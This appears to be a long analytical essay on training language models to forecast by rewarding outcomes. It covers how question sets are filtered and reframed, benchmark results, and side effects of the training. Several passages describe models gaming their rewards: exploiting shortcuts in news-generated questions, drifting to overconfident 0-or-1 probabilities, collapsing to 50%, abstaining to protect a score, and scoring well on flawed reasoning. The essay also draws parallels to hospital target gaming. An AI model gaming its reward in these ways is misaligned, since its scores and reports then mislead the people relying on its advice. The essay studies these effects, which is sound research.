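Even an accurate forecast may not affect a decision. When Tetlock was asked whether readers of intelligence reports wanted finer probabilities, he said it depended enormously on the reader. Treasury secretaries like Robert Rubin and Larry Summers would want them, he said, but not every policymaker would. He also admitted that people can easily dismiss a single forecast, since Spanish bond yields, for example, are weak evidence of whether the eurozone will survive. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis suggested that decision-makers might get more use from alternative stories of what could happen, because a forecast affects a decision only through some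 view of how the world works. These are the impressions of experienced people, and they don't show how often officials ignore forecasts.

Sometimes the checkable quantity is the wrong one to forecast. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecasting question could ask about confirmed cases because health agencies published them every day. A hospital planner needed to know about all infections, including those that no test had detected. Suppose infections fall from 20,000 to 15,000 over a month while the share that tests detect rises from one in ten to one in five. Confirmed cases then rise from 2,000 to 3,000. A forecaster who predicts 3,000 gets an excellent score, but a planner who uses that forecast as a guide to infections prepares for a surge when infections are actually falling.

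Track records might make officials more willing to listen. Tetlock and colleagues ask whether a prudent president would have been more likely to act on warnings of a pandemic in late 2019 if the briefers had had measured records of accuracy. This seems plausible, but they present no evidence for it.

### How people weigh numbers against words

An adviser who treats every part of a problem equally well could still mislead the minister if the minister gives too much weight to the parts with numbers. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give more weight to attributes shown as numbers, in 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. Participants were not scored on a target. They chose between two options, each better on one attribute, and the researchers randomly varied which attribute appeared as a number and which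 appeared as words, letter grades, symbols or bars.

| Choice | Participants | Option | Chose it when its strength was a number | Chose it when its weakness was a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Better rated, more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
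| Promotion | About 1,000 | More likely to advance, less likely to stay | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Worker hired for a quiz | 1,000 | Better at mathematics, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
| Charity, in person | 701 | Better finances, worse culture | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, US national sample | 602 | Better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |

The gaps run from 12 to 30 percentage points. In the promotion experiment, two further groups saw both attributes in the same format. In these groups, 27.9% of participants chose the employee more likely to advance when both attributes were in numbers, and 32.7% did when both were in words, a difference that could easily be chance. Mixing the formats therefore distorted the choice, even though the researchers told participants exactly which number each phrase stood for, such as 95% for "almost certain." Participants who hired a worker for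 the quiz earned a bonus for each of the worker's correct answers. Mathematics scores predicted quiz performance better, and participants who saw them only as bars earned 6% less.

The likely cause is that people find numbers easier to compare. In an experiment about funding a park, 84.1% chose the project with the greater community benefit when benefit was shown as a round score out of 100, compared with 75.0% when efficiency was shown that way. When the scores were awkward, such as 51/68 and 23/92, 72.7% chose that project when benefit was scored and 78.4% when efficiency was. In the national charity experiment, the effect was larger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but measured mathematical ability made no significant difference. A minister who feels comfortable with figures may therefore be more susceptible to the effect than one who doesn't.

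In its summary of the research, Chicago Booth passes on the advice that people presenting a trade-off should stress how large one side is if they can't put a number on it. A doctor might do this for quality of life when a cancer patient is comparing treatments by life expectancy, and an AI adviser could do the same for future renters. But the experiments used attributes with a definite size, which the researchers could express with or without numbers. There is no agreed weight that a minister should give to future renters, and the distortion in that case could be larger or smaller.

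### Soft variables in court and the aims of policy

The law professor Laurence Tribe had foreseen much of this. Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, argued against a proposal to let jurors combine evidence with a formula for updating probabilities. The proposal's example is a murder with a knife that carries a palm print matching the defendant's, of a kind found on one person in a thousand. Suppose the other evidence puts the chance that he did it at 25%. If the killer would certainly leave a print, and an innocent man's print could match only by coincidence, the chance becomes

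0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.001) = 0.997

Tribe pointed out that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the handle, and that someone might have framed the defendant. If each of these has a 10% chance, the result is roughly

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.101) = 0.75

The lawyer and the statistician who made the proposal had overlooked the possibility of a frame-up. Tribe thought they missed it because it was hard to fit into their formula, and he called the general problem "the dwarfing of soft variables." He concluded that putting numbers on some of the important factors could lead to more mistakes than putting numbers on none. He also noticed something close to recasting. The formula concerns whether the defendant used the knife to kill, but murder also requires intent, and jurors would keep looking back at the imposing number on the board.

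Tribe had no evidence from experiments with juries. His example also gives the other side an argument for using mathematics, since a calculation revealed how much the frame-up mattered. He accepted this, and said that he objected to the formal use of such methods at trial, not to mathematical analysis in general.

The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2013) argues in *The Aims of Public Policy Address* that what analysts can quantify influences which aims a government pursues, although people usually assume that politicians or voters have already chosen them. In the United States, a White House office must approve regulators' cost-benefit analyses. When a pollutant causes several diseases, the Environmental Protection Agency often counts only the ones whose costs it can estimate and lists the rest in an appendix, which people rarely discuss again. If the diseases in the appendix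 account for most of the harm, the agency may never propose a rule.

A calculation can similarly include the distant future but give it almost no weight. Analysts commonly value a benefit less for each year it lies ahead, partly because the total would otherwise grow without limit. In Bueno de Mesquita's example, each year of delay multiplies a benefit's value by 0.9, and a life is worth $7 million. Saving a billion lives in 200 years is then worth just under $5 million today, so a $10 million policy certain to save them would fail a cost-benefit test.

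### The case for keeping score

Unscored judgment also has a poor record. Tetlock's earlier tournaments found that political experts were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence did not match how often they were right. Famous commentators have little reason to submit to scoring, because their admirers already expect them to win, so even winning would gain them nothing. Professional life can also reward overconfidence. In a discussion at Tetlock's class about the intelligence analysts who thought they had found Osama bin Laden, the political scientist Robert Axelrod observed that an analyst who says 95% and is right does fine, while one who says 100% becomes the person everyone consults. A proper scoring rule removes this advantage of overstating confidence.

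England's hospitals had kept patients waiting for decades before the star ratings. Without targets, care could also be poor in the areas nobody measured. In the 1990s a Bristol hospital had very high death rates in children's heart surgery, though the official inquiry did not find that its staff were bad or uncaring.

Bueno de Mesquita himself calls quantification essential. It forces people to define their terms and face trade-offs, and it gives opponents something definite to dispute. He thinks a government that quantified less would almost certainly pass more wasteful rules.

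Scoring people's forecasts may also improve their judgment on unscored questions, an effect the multitask model allows. Tetlock says that the most opinionated people become a little more circumspect once they join a forecasting tournament, and this habit could carry over to their other opinions. He gives no figures for how much more circumspect they become.

### What carries over to a trained model

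Much of the hospital gaming depended on human motives. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints," who report their own failures, from "honest triers," who neither report nor hide them. "Reactive gamers" share the government's goals but exploit its targets, and "rational maniacs" conceal what they are doing. Under targets, honest triers can become gamers once they see how honesty disadvantages them. A model undergoing outcome-scored training, which has no career to protect, is shaped only by its earlier training and the updates that follow each reward.

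That difference is less reassuring than it might seem, because training can favor easy predictions even if nothing in the model resembles a decision to game the score. However, some of the hospitals' methods have no close parallel in models. Ambulance staff could change a nine-minute response to an eight-minute one in the records their employers relied on. A model can't alter its results this way if its questions are resolved from independent news reports.

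People also keep skills that they stop using for a while. An eye doctor whose follow-up clinics are cancelled still knows how to examine a returning patient, and can resume when the target changes. In a model, however, further training may weaken a neglected ability. People can also work hard without a reward for results. Tetlock's team paid every forecaster the same regardless of accuracy, and the best ones still worked hard, out of curiosity and for status.

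Two of the human findings apply to AI advisers almost unchanged. People still choose the training questions, under the same pressure for quick and clear answers that IARPA faced. People also read the advice, and they may give a precise rent forecast more weight than a paragraph about fairness, no matter how the developer trained the model.

One advantage developers have over health ministries is that they can run a controlled comparison. England could compare itself only with Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which differed from it in many other ways, whereas a developer can take two copies of the same model, train only one on outcomes, and ask both whether to extend the rent freeze.

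## Which questions enter the training and test sets

That comparison requires thousands of questions with known answers. Increasingly, language models draft these questions from news articles and other models discard most of the drafts, following rules that researchers write in prompts. Several teams have published their prompts and the number of questions left after each step, so the claim about selection is the easiest of the four to check.

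### From 744,963 drafts to 52,183 questions

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* introduced OpenForesight, a training set that began with 248,321 English-language articles from June 2023 to April 2025. Forbes supplied 44% of them, the Hindustan Times 32%, and the Irish Times, Deutsche Welle and CNN the rest. A language model wrote three questions per article, each with an answer taken from the text.

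| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Drafts | 744,963 |
| Discard invalid questions | 295,274 |
| Keep the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove questions that give away the answer | 150,500 |
| Remove questions with numeric answers | 62,279 |
| Keep questions that resolve in 2024 or later | 52,183 |

About 60% of the draft questions failed validation, most often because the article did not give an unambiguous answer. About 40% of the articles had no questions left. A column on whether rent control is fair to newcomers would probably be among them unless it also reported an event.

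Removing numeric answers cut the remaining questions by another 59%. The prompt required an answer of at most three words that appears verbatim in the article, describes something that has already happened, and is the only correct one. Names of people make up about 45% of the answers and places 20%. Colors, currencies and months account for about 1% each. One question asks which country will host the 2025 climate summit, and another asks in which month a Marvel film will come out.

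So the filter favors crisp answers, not numbers as such. Even the most checkable part of the advice on the rent freeze would fail it. "By how much will advertised rents rise?" has a numeric answer, and "Will they rise by more than 4%?" is a yes-or-no question, which the prompts discourage. A question about which party leader will oppose the extension would be fine. (The developers did add about 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.)

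The prompts asked for questions that matter to many people, but the selecting model compared impact only among drafts that had already passed the checks. When several drafts from one article passed, it had to choose the one with the greatest impact. A question could qualify with only one day between its start and its resolution. The developers left out long-form forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them.

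### How question writers recast a question

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe how questions enter a set. They work at FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, and they wanted questions for testing such systems, not for training them. They started from 2,500 pieces of text, or "seeds". These were 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for 2030 and 2035, with one explanation for each company in the S&P 500 share index.

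An AI agent with web access proposed up to seven "proto-questions" from each seed. A proto-question has a clear general meaning but is worded too loosely to resolve. A second agent then rewrote each one, defining every important term and naming a source that would settle the answer.

The prompt for this agent recommends finding a specific indicator that can stand in for something larger. In its example, instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, the agent could ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours, since "missile" is much easier to define than "war". The proxy is sensible, but a defense minister might care just as much about a blockade in which nobody fired, which would count as a No.

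Here the question writers recast the question before any forecaster sees it. Under their prompt, faithfulness to the original is desirable but comes second to the quality of the new question. A good question must have a source that will certainly exist on the closing date, an outcome that a person can verify in about ten minutes, and real uncertainty. The prompt also encourages changing numerical thresholds to make the outcome harder to predict. A question writer might therefore ask whether rents will rise by 4%, because the odds are about even, when the minister is worried about an 8% rise that would push tenants into arrears.

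Three more agents graded each question on quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. A question needed the top grade from all three to be kept. Of 14,073 questions, 1,499 remained after this grading and the removal of duplicates. No grader's task included comparing the new question with the proto-question or asking who would use the answer.

Bosse and colleagues list unambiguous resolution, timely resolution and rewarding skill among the primary qualities they want in questions. They treat decision relevance as secondary because usefulness depends on who is deciding and in what situation. They also want the set as a whole to be "consequential", meaning that it should exercise skills that carry over to important uses.

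Every question had to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025, including those generated from forecasts for 2030 and 2035. A forecast about a company's revenue in 2035 could therefore only produce questions about the next three months.

This process would not teach a model trained on the rewritten questions to recast questions itself, at least not directly. The model would never receive the proto-question, so it could not be rewarded for replacing it.

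### What the policy questions leave out

The topics in the FutureSearch set are mostly serious ones.

| Topic | Share of the 1,499 questions |
|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 22.5% |
| US government and public policy | 12.6% |
| Macroeconomics and markets | 11.7% |
| International security and diplomacy | 11.2% |
| Court cases and investigations | 10.0% |
| Gaza war diplomacy | 8.1% |
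| Sports and politics forecasts | 6.5% |
| Atlantic hurricanes and extreme weather | 5.6% |
| Oversight of Iran's nuclear program | 4.1% |
| Commercial space launches and regulation | 3.9% |
| COP30 climate negotiations | 1.9% |
| Elections and vote outcomes | 1.9% |

A question on a serious topic can still be of little help in making decisions. One question is whether Britain's Sentencing Bill will "receive Royal Assent on or before 31 Dec 2025". The answer would help a justice minister mainly with scheduling. She would also need to know how the bill will affect the prison population and reoffending, and whether the new sentences are just.

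Another question is whether any of the main decision texts from the 2025 climate summit will include the exact words "phase-out of fossil fuels". If the negotiators settled on slightly different words with the same meaning, the answer would be No. Even after learning the answer, an energy minister would still have to find out whether any country will burn less coal because of the phrase.

The gap is sometimes much smaller. "Will CDC-reported U.S. measles cases in 2025 reach at least 2,000?" is close to a question a health department would ask for itself. The department would still need to know how many cases go unreported, where the unvaccinated children live and what might persuade their parents to vaccinate them.

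Bosse and colleagues had outside forecasters rate a sample of 149 questions. The raters accepted 75.2%, called 16.8% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They judged whether each question would work in a forecasting contest, so the 75.2% is not an estimate of how many would help someone make a decision.

The answers were also lopsided, with 70.6% of the questions resolving No. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved No, because governments and bodies like the EU are slow. A model trained on many such questions would correctly learn that official timetables slip. It would learn much less about which plans arrive late and which never arrive, because both count as No at three months. That difference matters to a minister who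 wants to know whether a neighboring government will really build the homes it has promised.

Requiring automatic resolution may also skew a set toward famous events. News outlets would certainly report an American attack on Greenland, so an agent that finds no such report can safely answer No. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence when the question is whether the US Treasury added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The graders accepted that question, but the main resolving agents got it wrong. Agents also had trouble with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF documents. Much of a housing ministry's information about rents is probably stored in places like these.

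### Questions from prediction markets and from the news

Developers can copy questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites instead of writing their own. The users of those sites choose topics they enjoy, according to Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025). *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, their paper, reproduces a breakdown of the questions in ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters that draws on several sites. Of the 914 questions from the betting market Polymarket, 51% were about sports and 21% about politics. Metaculus questions leaned toward science and technology, at 24%. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the largest category was "other", at 41%. Manifold users ask many questions about their own lives, such as whether they will go to the gym today.

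*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selected for popularity more directly. It started with 13,671 Polymarket events that opened and closed within a nine-month window. Requiring a lifetime of at least eight days left 9,051, and requiring steady trading, the largest cut, left 1,965. It then dropped events whose price implied near certainty or moved too little, and then events that the news barely covered or whose outcome had leaked into the articles. The final training set had 1,338 events, and *AlphaBet* (2026) has since built outcome-scored training on it.

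Ye and colleagues needed market prices that reflected what people believed on a given day, and prices are a better guide to this when trading is steady. Requiring steady trading also means that a question enters the set only if enough people want to bet on it. Some bets are about policy, such as those on the New York rent freeze, but a market on the condition of rental flats in 2046 would probably attract few traders.

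Questions generated from news don't depend on gamblers' tastes, but they have other problems. News reports cover what happened far more often than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset that another team had generated from daily news. One question was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions this specific, though they admit that the judgment is subjective.

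A forecaster who suspects that such questions come from news stories can simply answer yes, without thinking about the future. To measure how much shortcuts help, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the dataset's multiple-choice questions and gave it no news. It answered up to 80% of later four-option questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On ordinary yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the same kind of model was right 55% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

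OpenForesight avoids the bias toward yes by asking "who" or "which" instead, but these questions give away part of what will happen. One question made with the same method asks who will give Harvard one week to produce records for a review of its exchange visitor program. The answer was Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, but the wording reveals that somebody will make the demand, which was most of the news. A university president trying to look ahead would have had to think of that possibility herself.

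### How far ahead the questions look

Recent training sets mostly have short horizons, as the theory gives reason to expect. Test sets vary more. *WorldReasoner* (2026) contains 345 questions, 248 from news articles and 97 from Polymarket. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines 254 questions written by AI agents with 33 from Polymarket. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a model partly on questions they generated from about 800 websites. They tested it on ForecastBench, on a weekly test called FutureX, and on Polymarket-Sim, which they built because waiting a week or more for results was slowing their work.

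| Question set | Use | Time until resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket-Sim (Chai and colleagues) | Test | One day |
| FutureX | Test | Up to a week |
| Generated questions (Chai and colleagues) | Training | Three to seven days |
| FutureSearch (Bosse and colleagues) | Test | Up to about ten weeks |
| *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, first release | Test | 2 to 184 days |
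| *WorldReasoner* | Test | Median of 86 days, mean of 174 |
| ForecastBench, statistical questions | Test | Seven days to ten years |

ForecastBench is the exception in including questions that resolve years ahead, which it does by keeping the questions very simple. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), it releases 500 questions every two weeks, half from markets and forecasting sites and half from statistical series. Each question from a statistical series asks how a quantity will compare with its present value on up to eight dates, the last ten years away. The templates listed by Paleka and colleagues include whether a share price will be higher than on the day of the forecast, whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher, and whether a country will see more violent events than its recent average.

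A housing version of this would ask whether the country will have more rental flats in 2036 than in 2026. A good answer would help the minister, even though it wouldn't isolate the effect of the freeze. But the scores researchers publish come from the questions that resolve soonest. Chai and colleagues collected forecasts at the end of August 2026 and reported results for the 229 questions that had resolved by September 16.

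They trained the forecaster on another model's grades of its searches, evidence and reasoning, rather than on outcomes. The grader didn't know what happened, so they could have included questions about 2036. Their generated questions still resolved within a week, which raises doubt about how much of the short-termism is forced. Perhaps they wanted the training questions to resemble the tests, or perhaps short questions have become the custom.

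Some filters remove short questions instead. The eight-day minimum in *Forecast-Dojo* removed a third of its initial events. Researchers who copy questions from Manifold often drop those that attracted few forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues found that this removes many short questions, since they close before many forecasters arrive.

### The case for strict filters

The people who build these sets have a good defense. Regulation, government, markets and international security make up 58% of the FutureSearch questions, and a government would pay for better forecasts on many of them. Precise questions are also hard to write, and their value is easy to overlook. Metaculus, where people write and edit the questions, has had to annul about 8% of them. Bosse and colleagues estimate from a careful human check of 100 of their own questions that about 4% need annulling.

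Vague questions harm training. Suppose a model must forecast whether "relations between landlords and tenants will worsen". If two reasonable resolvers would give different answers, the reward depends on which one the developer used, and the model learns to predict that resolver's judgments. Vague questions about values are worse, because no later event will reveal the resolver's mistakes.

*Curating the Future*, a later version of the OpenForesight paper, reports that training on unfiltered questions made models worse. This is strong evidence for filtering, but weaker evidence for filtering out everything vague, because the main problem was that draft questions gave away their own answers. Over 40% of the questions selected as the best from their articles contained the answer word for word. Once the developers removed these giveaways, training helped, and the remaining filters made it more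 efficient. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than training on 30,000 from which only the giveaways had been removed. But the developers measured this on questions that had passed the same kind of filter. Training on the discarded questions could have helped the model with less tidy problems without improving its score on that test.

The selection claim holds almost by definition for value judgments and framing. The rules for these sets exclude questions that no article can settle, such as how much a sitting tenant's security is worth compared with a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. If people ask advisers such questions at all, the sets underrepresent them. Questions about long-run effects are underrepresented rather than excluded, and ForecastBench shows that developers can reduce the imbalance. None of these teams compared its questions with a sample of what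 ministers or anyone else actually ask, so the size of the gap is unknown.

The lists of questions also don't show what a model learns from them. On the Sentencing Bill question, one model might work out who gains from the bill, who loses, and how hard each group will fight, which is good practice for weighing interests. Another might learn only that bills usually take longer than planned. If both give a probability of 20%, they get the same reward.

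## What training on outcomes changed in forecasting models

Several teams have compared the same model before and after outcome-scored training on such questions, and the trained version nearly always gave better probabilities. Some of these studies also recorded what happened to skills that the reward didn't cover, such as searching for evidence or writing readable reasoning, and those results bear most directly on the neglect claim.

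### How much the forecasts improved

In 2025, Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model related to the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, giving it news headlines with each question. They trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, for *Future-as-Label*. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" *AlphaBet* reports a training run on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model that searched old news itself.

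| Model | Training questions | Reward | Test questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Brier score | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 generated | Log score | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 10,000 generated | Brier score | A Metaculus tournament | 38.6 | 45.8 |
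| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028 Polymarket events, at several dates each | Brier score | 230 Polymarket events | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. Lower numbers in the table are better except for gpt-oss-120b, which was tested on a Metaculus scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The GLM-4.5-Air figures add up the squared errors over every possible answer, so they tend to be higher than the others.

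The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.190, better than the 0.202 of o1, a much larger OpenAI model, but well behind the 0.151 of Polymarket's own prices. Its score combines seven forecasts per question, which usually helps a little. In *Future-as-Label*, combining forecasts helped much less than training. The median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B scored 0.239, while the trained model scored 0.179. Training also improved calibration, reducing the average gap between Qwen3-32B's stated probabilities and how often the events happened from 0.22 to 0.10.

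Mantic's model improved this much only when it was given research that other AI agents had prepared on each question and tools for describing when an event might happen. Without these, training added 3 points instead of 7, and the model never reached the assisted version's starting score.

Some of the gains were probably easy to get. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions resolved Yes, and a forecaster who gave that probability every time would score 22.3 on Mantic's test without reading any news. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that outcome rewards may encourage models to fall back on such averages. Since gpt-oss-120b already scored well above 22.3 before training, it must have learned something more. Qwen3-32B is harder to judge because it started at 0.247, barely better than answering 50% every time.

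Mantic's result has another weakness. Its training questions ran to December 2025, but its test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so training could have taught the model facts about the test period. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by dating every test forecast after the last training outcome.

### Why developers had to adjust the reward

A proper scoring rule should reward honest probabilities, but the training method can undo this. The usual method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question, and its standard version divides their scores by their spread. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model answers 90% once and 100% once. The 100% answer scores 0.01 higher if the event happens, and the 90% answer scores 0.19 higher if it doesn't, so the 90% answer does better on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal, so training favors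 the 100% answer, which scores higher nine times in ten.

Turtel and colleagues found that after standard GRPO, 39.3% of one model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, 7.9% were. *AlphaBet* reports that the division made a larger model's probabilities worse, while its favored answer was right about as often. A minister using that model would hear the most likely outcome about as reliably as without the division, but with too much confidence.

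*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes a different problem, which came up in training the 8-billion-parameter OpenForecaster. The model gives a short answer to each question, along with the probability q that the answer is right. A Brier-type score gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If a guess has a chance p of being right, the best policy is to state q = p, which earns

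p(2p − p²) − (1 − p)p² = p²

on average. For a guess with a 10% chance that is 0.01, barely more than the 0 available for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. This is why the version trained on that score alone gave up so often. Adding one point for each right answer raises the average to p + p², or 0.11. Honest confidence is still the best policy, because the extra point doesn't depend on q.

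Rewarding only right answers had the opposite problem. The model's probabilities scored below zero, worse than if it had reported zero confidence in every answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that such rewards treat a confident error and a cautious guess alike. The combined reward produced the most accurate answers without making the probabilities worse. On 302 later questions, OpenForecaster answered only a third correctly, but its Brier-type score beat that of the untrained gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times its size.

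Small differences between rewards affect the results. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained on several proper scoring rules, using 965 held-out questions. Every trained model had a better Brier score than the untrained model, but the models trained on the Brier score and the log score each did best on the score they were trained on.

### When outcomes were too noisy

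Training on outcomes can also fail outright. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) found that small Qwen models trained on real outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question.

To test whether noise was to blame, Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. One copy of a model got a higher reward the closer it came to the true answer. A second copy was rewarded the same way, but its target was randomly set to 100 with that probability and to 0 otherwise, much as an event either happens or doesn't. After 512 problems, the first copy was right about 75% of the time, the second about 65%, and a third, rewarded only for correct formatting, about 67.5%. In a note from October 2026, Levy regrets dividing scores by their spread in these runs and says this weakens the outcome-based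 results.

Levy had more success with Polymarket prices as the target. After training, a model with only 1.5 billion parameters matched the prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did when both were given the same short news summary. With longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models.

*Reinforcement Learning on Forecasting Will Give Us a Superhuman Forecaster*, ivy0's follow-up to the thesis, reports that training on prices from busy markets quickly improved forecasts on similar questions but generalized poorly to others. The suggested reason is that popular markets attract so much commentary that a model learns to look up other people's forecasts instead of reasoning for itself. Training on real outcomes worked once the model was much larger (DeepSeek V3.1) and could search archived web pages. This matters for the minister because few people will have published odds on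 the questions she most needs answered.

### Side effects on readability, search and reasoning

In one of the 2025 runs, the model's reasoning became partly unreadable. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a sentence about the Super Bowl, and elsewhere it broke off halfway through words. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but didn't end it. This is a simple form of neglect, since a Brier score doesn't reward reasoning for being understandable. It was also easy to reduce, because software can detect gibberish more easily than it can detect, for example, an unfair paragraph about future renters.

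*AlphaBet* applied OpenForecaster's method, which supplies the articles with each question, to GLM-4.5-Air and then let the model do its own research. The trained model made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score was slightly worse than the untrained model's on the main test, though the difference could be due to chance, and better on a second test. AlphaBet's own training made search part of the task, and the articles its model found were more useful even to other models, whose Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.016. Search skill therefore seems to have declined when training left it out, and it improved when the reward depended on it.

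A model can search less and still become better calibrated. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model that did its own research, on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, while its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The model narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 (lower is better). But the questions were hard, and both models did slightly worse than they would have by answering 50% every time.

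A forecast can score well despite poor reasoning. Afifi and colleagues published their trained model's full research on whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. The model looked up his positions in the 2024 campaign and listed as an open question whether he would soften them if elected, although he was already president. It gave a 20% probability, no meeting took place, and the forecast earned an excellent Brier score of 0.04. A minister would presumably notice the mistake in a briefing, but it did not affect the score.

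Lee and colleagues had warned that models can easily earn forecasting rewards without proper reasoning. Chai and colleagues looked for signs of this in 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without them. With only 30 questions, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage for sound reasoning, which would matter over thousands of training questions. Still, the result suggests that training on outcomes corrects bad reasoning slowly. Chai and colleagues instead rewarded research and reasoning, and the better of their two trained models improved its Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.192 to 0.151.

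### How far calibration carried over

The best evidence against the neglect claim comes from OpenForecaster. After training, its confidence matched its accuracy better on three tests unrelated to forecasting, SimpleQA (obscure facts), GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). Its training had not rewarded calibration on such questions. This fits the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model where tasks reinforce each other.

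The skill that carried over may just be stating lower probabilities. One question used to track OpenForecaster's progress was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by the end of July 2025. The model never gave the correct answer, India, but its confidence in its answers fell from 85% to 60% and then to 30%. An overconfident model will become better calibrated on almost any test if it learns to lower its probabilities. That is still useful in an adviser, which could decline to answer when its confidence is low. It helps less with value judgments, because they have no correct answers to calibrate against.

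Forecasting skill barely carried over from one question format to another. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions raised the Brier-type score on open questions only from −0.009 to 0.004, where higher is better. Training on 20,000 open questions raised it to 0.086 but didn't improve the model's answers to yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The model improved on both formats only when trained on a mix of them. If practice at predicting whether a rent freeze will be extended does so little for predicting who will oppose it, we shouldn't readily assume that it improves judgment about whether rent is the right target.

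### Forecasts further ahead

OpenForecaster also answered questions that resolve as late as 2028. Nobody can check those answers yet, so the test measures whether they are consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add to 100%. The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of consistency. The appendix gives 15% and 4%, and the averages of its ten checks match these smaller figures. On the check involving opposites, the trained model was 46% worse on one measure and 37% worse on the other.

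Consistency tends to go with accuracy but can't replace it. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass the check on opposites perfectly.

*AlphaBet* reports more encouraging evidence about horizons, though over a much shorter range. Its model was trained to forecast each event from several dates instead of one. This improved its Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the outcome and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. Longer-range forecasts therefore gained more, at least over weeks and months. It is unknown whether the pattern extends to the rental stock in 2036.

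### From answering questions to writing memos

Every model in these studies received its question from someone else and replied with a probability or a short answer. The researchers measured accuracy and calibration, and sometimes consistency or the amount of searching. They did not test whether training changed how a model weighs competing interests, whether the model could pick out the right problem, or whether its answers helped anyone make a decision.

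The closest thing to a test of usefulness is a betting simulation. Turtel and colleagues estimated that one-share bets based on their best model's forecasts would have earned $52 on $433 staked, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all of the profit came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%, so the model added something where traders were most unsure. That is valuable to a bettor, but betting profits don't show whether the model would help a minister decide what to do about rents.

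Unlike a forecaster, an adviser writing a memo also decides which events are worth predicting, how much space to give a topic such as housing supply, and whether to recommend anything. None of these runs left such choices to the model, so they couldn't have detected recasting, and they give no reason to think it wouldn't occur if developers trained on whole memos.

The follow-up by ivy0 comes closest to advice. Its later training runs included personal questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" alongside questions from Metaculus. The resulting models did best on 100 Metaculus questions from spring 2026, but the post gives no separate results for the personal questions. It also proposes rewarding a model for predicting which advice a user would be happy with after following it. As in the shopping experiment, the reward would depend on a person's later opinion.

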